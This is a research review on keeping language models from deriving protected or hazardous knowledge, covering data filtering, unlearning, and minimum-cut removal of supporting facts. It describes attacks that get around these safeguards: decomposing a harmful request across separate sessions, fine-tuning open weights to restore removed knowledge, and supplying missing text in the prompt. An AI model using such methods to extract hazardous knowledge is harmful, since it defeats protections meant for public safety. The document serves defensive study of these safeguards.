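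The researchers examined the model's internal values and found that it had identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer. The remaining layers then had to look up a fact about that entity. They had never been trained to do this for facts the model had learned only in isolation, because during training the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output symbol.

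The researchers found two remedies that worked well. One was to train the upper layers further on the isolated facts, in the form that the lower layers pass on. The other was a looped design that runs the input through the same layers twice, so that the bridge entity goes back to the layers that can look up facts. The obstacle is therefore partly architectural, and a developer might remove it simply to make a model more capable.

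Larger models can still do poorly at joining facts without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test prompt supplied all the facts, which were three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, followed by a question. The best models scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

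A model can also answer correctly without connecting the facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer "the United States" only because that country and her name often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, and they therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

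For inference control, a shortcut of this kind is still a leak, because the user gets the protected fact either way. But the distinction affects the remedy, because a developer who searches for documents that mention both Ada and Mira won't find two separate documents that each mention Tomas.

A model's failure to connect facts without writing out its steps offers little reassurance, because users can ask it to work step by step, and many current models do so by default. Once the model has written "Tomas", finding his mother takes only one step. A developer who tests a removal by demanding immediate answers will probably underestimate what the model can derive.

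### A bound on the risk from combined answers

In all these experiments, a single model combines the facts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who asks a model separate questions in unconnected sessions and combines the answers elsewhere. The paper proves a theorem about how the risk depends on the model's quality and proposes a monitor that looks for related questions across sessions.

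Suppose the person asks k questions, all of which the model may answer. Some fixed procedure turns the k answers into a single text, and certain texts count as forbidden. Let R be the probability that the combined text is forbidden when the answers come from the deployed model. Let R* be the same probability when they come from the reference answer distribution, which is what a perfect learner with unlimited data of the same kind would end up with. The excess loss, Δ, measures how far the deployed model's answers are from that reference, and is zero when the two match exactly. Liao and colleagues prove that

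|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

if every question has the same average excess loss.

The proof takes four standard steps. First, excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Second, the sessions are independent, so the divergences of the k answers add up to kΔ. Third, combining the answers can't increase this total, because applying the same procedure to both sets of answers can't make them differ more. Finally, by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions by at most the square root of half the divergence.

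For five questions and an excess loss of 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms), R and R* differ by at most √0.025, or about 0.16. The limit rises to 0.5 at 0.1 nats and to 1 at 0.4 nats. A limit of 1 is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Those losses are for whole answers, while developers usually quote loss per token. In a 100-token answer, an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat. For five such answers the formula gives about 1.58, which is useless. To get back to 0.16, the model would have to be within 0.0001 nats per token of a perfect learner. The mathematics is sound, but a deployed model seems unlikely to come that close with answers of realistic length.

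The theorem also does not prove that risk rises with scale. If R* is 0.3 and the limit is 0.5, the deployed risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If a bigger model brings the limit down to 0.16, the risk must be between 0.14 and 0.46. It may have risen from 0.1 to 0.3, or fallen from 0.7 to 0.2. Liao and colleagues call the result conditional, since it matters only if the training data already support the forbidden text. They also assume that larger models have lower excess loss. Refusal training complicates that assumption because it deliberately moves a model away from the reference by making it decline questions the reference would answer.

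The inequality also helps the developer, because if data filtering brings R* close to zero, a model that closely matches its reference must also have a low risk.

### Instructions that the models never saw

Liao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 harmless entries from WikiHow, a website of everyday instructions. They had a language model break each entry into supporting facts, then added the facts, but not the original instructions, to a collection of ordinary web text. To take an invented example, instructions for descaling a kettle might become separate statements about mixing vinegar with an equal amount of water, boiling the mixture, and rinsing afterwards. The researchers then trained small three-layer models of five widths on this text and measured the probability each model assigned to the missing instructions.

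Wider models assigned them higher probabilities. This shows little by itself, since wider models usually predict any text better. The experiment needs a control to show what the supporting facts contributed, and the paper describes one in two conflicting ways.

According to the main text, the control was another 100 instructions, whose supporting facts were also in the training data. The original 100 were easier to predict, and the gap grew with width. But if both sets had supporting facts in the training data, the gap doesn't measure the effect of having them, and the original set may just have been easier to learn.

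The appendix describes a different comparison. One group of models trained on the facts behind the original 100 instructions and another on the facts behind the other 100, and the researchers scored both groups on the original 100. The second group would then be the control the experiment needs, because it lacks the supporting facts. The result also makes more sense under this version, since there is no obvious reason for a gap between two equally supported sets to grow with width. If the appendix is right, the experiment is decent evidence that wider models make better use of scattered facts.

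The result may still be fairly shallow, because the researchers required the supporting facts to keep every important quantity, material and step in order. Exposure to "equal parts vinegar and water" makes a model assign that phrase a higher probability in any later text, whether or not it has inferred how to descale a kettle. A further control that attached the same phrases to the wrong tasks would help to distinguish inference from familiarity with the phrases.

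The results also don't establish how high the risk is. Liao and colleagues prove that the risk, R, is at least e^(−L), where L is the total loss on a particular forbidden text. A total loss of 3 nats would therefore mean a risk of at least about 5 per cent. But the experiment reports loss per token. At 2 nats per token, a 100-token text has a total loss of 200 nats, which makes the guaranteed minimum risk practically zero.

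### Larger and smaller models on 600 harmful requests

Liao and colleagues also compared eight finished models on 600 harmful requests from 12 fields. Every model answered the same harmless-looking questions, and a panel of four other language models judged which model's combined answers would be more useful for the harmful purpose. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, larger models could give more useful answers than smaller ones.

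The table shows how six of the models responded to the individual questions. It also shows the average usefulness score, from 0 to 1, that the judges gave those models' combined answers in a separate test.

| Model | Refused outright | Partly refused | Did not refuse | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.20% | 1.23% | 98.57% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.17% | 4.10% | 94.73% | 0.96 |
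| Gemma3-1B | 1.87% | 3.50% | 94.63% | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.37% | 8.70% | 85.93% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.07% | 4.97% | 83.97% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80% | 19.23% | 78.97% | 0.98 |

In both families, the largest model refused more often than the smallest but still scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest score and also the highest rate of partial refusal, at 19.23 per cent of the questions. Liao and colleagues infer that partial refusals still supply useful fragments. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions without refusing at all, and those answers alone might account for its score.

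The judges are the weakest part of this comparison. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 requests, but all four agreed on only 123. Their agreement scored 0.066 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the usefulness scores, each judge gave full marks to between 69 and 90 per cent of the answers it rated. Even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85. Such a small model seems unlikely to be nearly as dangerous as GPT-5.2, so the judges may have been rewarding text that only sounded specific and convincing.

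No human experts checked the scores. The researchers also did not compare the results with what the same models would reveal if someone made each request directly or asked all the questions in one conversation, so the experiment can't show how much risk the separate sessions added.

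## Filtering training data so that the model never learns the hazardous material

Data filtering is meant to keep hazardous material out of a model's weights so that nobody can extract it later.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. The filtering targeted the knowledge covered by the biology part of WMDP, the set of proxy questions introduced earlier.

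### From a blocklist to a trained model

The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, they gave a language model 15,231 of the 24,453 biology papers collected for WMDP, which contain the proxy knowledge, and had it pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk, and the researchers discarded terms that were too common in general biology papers.

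A program searches every training document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document goes into the training set without further checks, as about 92 per cent of the web documents did. The search takes little compute. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The terms include "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which could easily appear in harmless text such as a medical student's notes.

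The second stage is a classifier that reads each flagged document. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lecture transcripts, exams and articles to teach the classifier to recognise the same material in other forms. The classifier divides a long document into chunks and estimates how likely each chunk is to be hazardous. If any estimate is above about 1 per cent, the program removes the whole document.

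The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more science and more worked instructions. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount.

The strictest filter used the blocklist alone and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the second phase. Adding the classifier in the second phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent. Even with both stages used throughout, filtering needed only 0.83 per cent as much computing as training.

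### What the filtered models had not learned

The table shows the models' scores on two versions of the WMDP biology test and on four tests of general knowledge and language. Guessing gives 25 per cent on both biology tests.

| Filter | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
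| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the second phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

The original WMDP biology test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a version with hidden options, in which the model never sees the four answers together and the researchers check which one it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored close to chance on this version but about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of those 10 points may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, although the scores can't rule out some leftover knowledge.

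Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to multiple-choice questions. Extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points each, so the gap between them remained.

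The unfiltered model had learned little of this biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the full public test, to save money for the filtering experiments. On the harder multiple-choice version it scored 43 per cent, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored about 65 per cent. A model that learns more from each document might learn more of the hazardous material despite the filter.

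### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it what the filter removed. The researchers tried this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens from the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, where each step is one update to the weights. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They report that the filtered models resisted it substantially.

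For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Earlier researchers had found this the hardest safeguard of its kind to undo, but filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology proxy.

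O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and note that making WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000. That seems right for specialised knowledge that few people can recognise, but the difficulty of getting text offers less protection where the relevant papers are public and easy to identify.

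The researchers also tried adding false information about the removed subjects, hoping this would make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone. It made little difference to the attacks and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false documents exposed the models to enough of the subject to improve their guesses.

### When the prompt contains the missing text

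O'Brien and colleagues wrote a new test, with the help of a language model, to find out whether a filtered model could use hazardous information it had never learned. The test had 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a different biology paper. The prompt contained only the question in the closed-book version and also included the abstract in the open-book version.

The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could read and use facts they had not learned in training. So filtering limits what a model knows at release, but not what it can do with text that a user or a search tool supplies later. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions, even though the supplied text contained the answers. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

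This weakness could be useful for a closed-weight model. The researchers suggest that a developer could release a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

Each abstract contained the complete answer, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. The test therefore measured reading comprehension more than inference. A harder test would give the model several texts, each containing one supporting fact and none stating the conclusion.

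### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Suppose a ten-page newsletter from Harrow Tiles mentions Ms Ilves's salary once. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard all ten pages or let the salary through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, developed a filter that removes only the tokens about the unwanted subject.

They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology, the most closely related field. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. About 77 per cent of the documents contained at least one medical token, but a document classifier flagged only 18 per cent of them as medical. A document filter would therefore have left some medical content, often very little, in at least 59 per cent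 of all documents. Only about half the tokens in the documents it removed were medical.

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed text with a label on every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

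Labelling the whole training set this way would have cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program.

The study compared two ways of treating the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

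With either method, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers to common health questions were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Scores dropped slightly in biology but not in other subjects. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical performance.

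### How the effect changes with scale

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train it with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The researchers report that their models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, but 7,000 is nearly four orders of magnitude. They appear to have extrapolated the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. This affects the exact figure but not the ranking of the methods.

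Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training compute, to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text. This was true of both filtering and RMU, an unlearning method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison, but RMU lost its resistance faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering.

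That last ratio is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering. The experiments differ in subject, model size and competing method. They also measure recovery differently, one by test scores and the other by how well the model predicts text. Together they support the claim that filtering is harder to undo than changes made after training, but they don't establish how many times harder.

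Token filtering uses a classifier that needs only a small fraction of the computing required for training, but the filter is sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. The best classifier had an error rate of about 11 per cent against the reference labels, and adding even a few random errors made the filter much weaker. A developer can compensate by removing more text and relying on a large model to learn the wanted subjects from what remains, though this somewhat reduces performance in every subject. The filter also has to run from the start of training, because leaving it off for the first 40 per cent made it about ten times less effective.

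### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach keeps the hazardous text in the training data but controls which weights it changes. Cloud and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as gradient routing. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the weights that training calculates from an example. The developer reserves some weights for hazardous knowledge. When an example is labeled hazardous, the training program blocks its adjustments to all other weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

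Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They were especially interested in unlabelled hazardous text, which an ordinary filter would miss. They expected the separation to reinforce itself, because once the reserved weights have become good at predicting hazardous text, more of it should mostly adjust those same weights, whether or not it is labelled.

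To check this, they turned off the blocking and compared the size of the adjustments that hazardous and harmless test examples produced. Unlabelled hazardous examples did mainly affect the reserved weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* cautions that the direction of the adjustments probably matters too.

This is an advantage over filtering when labels are unreliable. It is less clear what happens to a textbook fact that helps to predict both harmless and hazardous text. If the reserved weights learn it, deleting them damages useful knowledge. If the other weights learn it, the model can still use it as a supporting fact. The comparison of hazardous and harmless examples does not show which is more likely. Rathi and Radford mention gradient routing as a possible alternative to filtering but do not test it against their method.

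### What developers report

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies use some basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found mentions of such filtering in documents from several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None of these developers gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters resemble the ones in the published experiments.

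Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about the categories of data removed, though not about the amounts. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and unnecessary or sensitive personal data. The company says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that it did not filter out hazardous biology specifically for Beam. To address that hazard, Reflection relies mostly on training the model to refuse, which a user with the weights can undo.

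Reflection also tested Beam on 200 questions about routine laboratory work in molecular biology. Beam got 48.5 per cent right, while the median expert scored below 33 per cent on questions chosen to match their own field. Most of the test covers ordinary professional knowledge, which a filter aimed at hazardous documents would be meant to leave in.

### What happens to harmless supporting facts

Filters of this kind score each document or token separately, according to its subject. In the payroll example, a classifier that recognises statements of one person's salary would remove "Ms Ilves earns 51,000" and keep both department totals. Although the classifier would be working correctly, the model could still find her salary by subtracting one total from the other.

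Filters remove some supporting facts, but largely by accident. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of the documents their two-stage filter removed. These included a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and documents about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably make many such mistakes. A supporting fact is more likely to be removed if it appears near vocabulary that triggers the filter, regardless of how much it contributes to a hazardous conclusion.

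The good results on general tests also point to a weakness of filtering, because the knowledge it preserves may be enough to infer some of what it removes. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model's knowledge of biology remained almost intact, as they intended. If someone could work out a piece of medicine from biology, the model would still contain most of the premises.

Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific facts than for toxicity, which is a general tendency that a model can show without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. This is still a hypothesis, although their own tests on two small models fit it. If it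 is right, it also suggests that filtering will fail when the premises of a hazardous conclusion are in thousands of textbooks, even if only a few papers state the conclusion.

Rathi and Radford recognise a related gap. Their classifier looks for medical knowledge, but they want to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text may not look medical. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. This shows how much a model can learn from fragments. Those fragments were in French, though, and a supporting fact can be harder to spot because it need not belong to the forbidden subject.

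Another weakness of loss masking is that the model still reads the medical tokens and may learn about them from the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and cite earlier work on out-of-context reasoning. They found that removal was harder to undo than masking, which is consistent with this possibility, but they did not test whether inference from context was the cause.

They also speculate that the benefit of scale could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from a few supplied in the prompt. But a model that has to work out what it was never taught may need to reason at length in writing, which would give a monitor more to examine. Both ideas are untested. The largest models in these two filtering studies had 6.9 billion and 1.8 billion parameters.

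Neither study tested whether a filtered model could rebuild the removed knowledge by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues scored immediate answers from models not trained to hold a conversation, and Rathi and Radford's models were too weak for long chains of reasoning. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment with the unnamed city. GPT-3.5 often worked out the answer even though the training documents never stated it, as if a perfect filter had removed it. But GPT-3.5 had an easier task than a filtered model would, partly because it already knew a great deal about Paris. A direct test would train one model on text with only the conclusion removed and another on text with some of the supporting facts removed as well, then let both reason step by step.

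## Removing the facts from which a hazardous conclusion follows

The filters in the previous section classified each document or token by its subject, so they could leave harmless premises in place. A developer can instead start from the protected conclusion, work out which facts lead to it, and remove some of them. Most research on this approach uses unlearning rather than filtering.

### Superficial and deep unlearning

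Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. A developer removes from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, so anyone who asks for those two facts can work out the one that was removed.

To state this exactly, let K be the set of facts the model knows, R a set of rules, and Ω(K, R) the deductive closure of K under those rules. If unlearning removes a set of facts U, the model keeps K ∖ U. It has deeply unlearned the target fact k if

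k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Unlearning a fact k is superficial if the model no longer contains k itself but k still follows from what remains. This test of removal applies Goguen and Meseguer's definition of the inference problem in databases.

The example uses the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. This can fail in real families, since Wyatt may be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Deep unlearning is always relative to a list of rules, and this list treats a likely inference as certain. A missing rule would be a bigger problem, because a target fact could pass the test and still follow from the remaining facts by a rule that isn't on the list.

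### Minimal removal sets

Wu and colleagues define a minimal removal set as a set of facts whose removal blocks the target inference, but only if the whole set is removed. This definition rules out wasteful solutions such as making the model forget everything, which would block any inference.

Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt and that Xavier's wife is Camila, and that the rules let a reader reverse such statements. Deleting "Wyatt's father is Xavier" now achieves nothing while "Xavier's child is Wyatt" remains. The developer can delete either of two minimal sets, one containing the target and both statements about Xavier and Wyatt, the other containing the target and both statements about the marriage.

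Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method by comparing the facts it removed, U, with whichever minimal set U\* it came closest to completing:

recall = |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

accuracy = |(K ∖ U\*) ∖ U| / |K ∖ U\*|

Recall is the share of the minimal set that the model has forgotten. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that it still knows. Suppose the model started with 700 facts and has forgotten three of them, namely the target, "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Camila's husband is Xavier". Either minimal set contains three facts, two of which the model has forgotten, so recall is 0.67. The model has also forgotten one of the 697 facts outside the set, so accuracy is 0.999. But the target can still be deduced, because both missing premises follow from their reversed statements.

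The same holds for any recall below 1. If the removed facts blocked the target, they would include a complete minimal set, and recall would be 1. At a recall of 0.8, therefore, the developer has removed most of the right facts, but the target is still derivable.

### A test on invented families

To test unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces. They wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four models (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) on the facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time.

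They used four methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to lower the probability the model assigns to the target text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model moves from its original state. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter, named after its first use, also trains such a copy but uses it to adjust the probability of each next word.

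No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest. Its recall averaged 0.75 at settings that kept accuracy at 0.8 or above, and its accuracy averaged 0.77 at settings that kept recall at 0.8 or above. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but blocking the inference was harder, partly because a single target could require removing more than ten facts. The losses fell mostly on related knowledge. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

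These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, and the methods trained only on the target fact, without being told which premises to remove. The experiment shows that making a model forget a conclusion doesn't reliably make it forget the premises. It didn't test what happens when the developer identifies the premises first.

### Finding the paths and cutting them

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents such a method, called Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC). It resembles searching a database schema for a second path, except that the program has to find the links by querying the model.

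Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two Harry Potter characters, are siblings. The program asks the model for facts about Ron, collects the names in its answer, and asks how each one is related to him. It repeats this for each new name, up to a fixed number of steps, and records every chain that reaches Ginny. One chain goes through their father, Arthur.

A model may associate names with Ron that it leaves out of its answer, so the program also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to read likely names from the model's intermediate layers. With the lens, the search found at least one valid path for 93 per cent of the targets on Google's Gemma4-31B, up from 76 per cent, and for 96 per cent on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, up from 91 per cent.

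A chain of facts can connect two people without showing how they are related, so a second language model judges whether the facts in each chain together support the target. The program also asks the original model a multiple-choice question about each fact to check that the model knows it.

The program then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and selects the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path. Confidence is a proxy for usefulness, on the assumption that losing a fact the model is more confident in does more harm. An existing unlearning method removes the selected facts along with the target.

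For example, suppose Harrow Tiles wants a model to forget that a painter called Jonas works for the Aurelia hotel. The model knows three supporting facts:

| Label | Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| a | Jonas painted the samples for project 12 | 0.9 |
| b | Project 12 is for the Aurelia | 0.6 |
| c | Jonas is on the rota for project 12 | 0.5 |

The paths are {a, b} and {b, c}. Fact b is on both, so removing it alone breaks both, with a penalty of 0.6. Choosing the fact with the lower penalty from each path separately would remove b and c, for a total penalty of 1.1. The total would be 1.4 for removing a and c, and 2.0 for removing all three.

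A removed fact may follow from other facts. If the model also knows that project 12 is in Bellweather Street and that the Aurelia is the only client there, it can infer b. Those facts form a longer path from Jonas to the hotel, and the search finds that path only if it is within the step limit.

### Why chains are easier to break than other derivations

The program can quickly find the set of facts with the lowest total penalty for removal because each derivation is a path between the same two ends. Each fact is like a pipe whose capacity equals its penalty. The greatest flow from Jonas to the Aurelia equals the total capacity of the lowest-capacity set of pipes that would stop the flow if blocked. Computer scientists call this set a minimum cut. In the example, a and c can together carry 1.4 as far as project 12, but b lets only 0.6 through. Standard methods find the minimum cut in a reasonable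 time even when the network has too many paths to list.

Many derivations don't have this form. Suppose a model knows that Ms Ilves and her colleague Mr Okafor earn 98,000 between them, that she earns 4,000 more than he does, and that doubling her pay would bring their combined pay to 149,000. Any two of these facts show that she earns 51,000. Removing one leaves the other two, so the developer has to remove two.

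These facts can't be arranged as links so that every pair that reveals the salary forms a path. In a two-step path, one link must touch the starting point and the other must touch the endpoint. With three facts, at least two must touch the same one of these points, so those two can't form a path, even though together they reveal the salary.

Without paths, the developer has a list of sets of premises and must remove at least one fact from each set while losing as little as possible. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard even if every derivation has only two premises. Su found the same obstacle when closing channels in databases. Wu and colleagues also faced it when looking for the best minimal set, so they generated a varied selection of sets at random.

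A developer could settle for a good set of facts to remove instead of the best one, for instance by repeatedly removing the fact that breaks the most remaining derivations relative to what is lost by removing it. Listing the derivations may therefore be harder than choosing which facts to remove.

### Results on two models

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter novels. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets, then compared removing the targets alone, along with all the support they had found, and along with the minimum cut.

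The effectiveness score gives a path 1 point if the treated model now gets at least one of the path's facts wrong or answers "unknown". Otherwise, the path's score is the proportional drop in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The overall score is the average over each target's paths and then over the targets. Local knowledge is the share of nearby facts, excluding the supporting facts, on which the model gives the same answer as before treatment.

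The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term, an addition to the training that rewards the model for keeping other facts.

| Model | Removed | Number of facts | Effectiveness | Local knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
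| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the effect of removing all the support and did much less damage. On Gemma, it preserved far more local knowledge but left many paths intact. The search may be partly responsible, because the cut can only break paths that the search finds. It found 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the novels.

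An average also hides the most important failures. A target on Gemma has about 28 paths in the reference graph, and someone needs only one of them to derive it. A score of 0.583 therefore probably leaves most targets derivable, and even 0.95 could leave many. A high score can also be misleading, because a badly damaged model gets every fact wrong. Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO scored 1.000 on Gemma when removing all the support, but the resulting models scored zero on local knowledge and reasoning.

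Wang and colleagues also checked whether the cut did better only because it used more training examples. They expanded Qwen's target-only set from 100 examples to 236 to match the cut. NPO with a retain term then scored 0.716, so about half its improvement from 0.555 to 0.883 came from the extra examples. For the other four methods, choosing supporting facts added only 0.03 to 0.07, and local knowledge fell in every case. The choice of facts seems to help, but less than the main results suggest.

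The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five unlearning methods, Qwen's score fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search finds a smaller share of the paths for the added targets. A hazardous subject could easily involve more than 200 conclusions, so this decline is a serious problem for using the method to prevent hazardous conclusions.

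### From fictional relations to dangerous expertise

Family relations are an unusually favourable case. Wu and colleagues could list all 48 rules because they had built the world the rules applied to. With a novel, a developer can at least check most relations against the text. No such list of rules exists for scientific knowledge, and much expertise consists of judging which partial clues to trust.

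In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe how uncertain evidence can add up. A model that has forgotten who runs a company may retain the facts that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. No single fact proves that this person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely. The researchers therefore had a language model judge how strongly the remaining facts supported each fact that was supposed to be forgotten. They found that the usual tests overestimated forgetting, and that related facts could undermine forgetting even when the model held them with low confidence.

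Inferences also take forms other than chains. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six forms, including ruling out alternatives and reasoning backwards from a consequence that didn't occur. For example, if everyone who works for the Aurelia has a key and Jonas has none, he doesn't work there. After task-vector unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 63.5 per cent of its original accuracy on questions that required a chain, but only 27.6 per cent on those that required backward reasoning. With another method, the same model did much better on chains than on ruling out alternatives. A developer who tests only one form can therefore miss leaks through the others. DUMIC searches for chains and was evaluated on them.

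In hazardous science, unlike in fiction, verifying a path requires some of the expertise that the developer wants to remove, because a person or model must recognise that certain harmless facts lead to the dangerous conclusion. The finished list of paths would also be dangerous to publish.

The premises may also be too useful to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) discusses an image model that should not produce Spider-Man. Deleting pictures of the character may not be enough, because the model could generalise from what remains. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but would remove far more than anyone intended. Similarly, a developer who deletes the premises of a chemical procedure may have to choose between leaving enough for the model to derive it and removing undergraduate chemistry.

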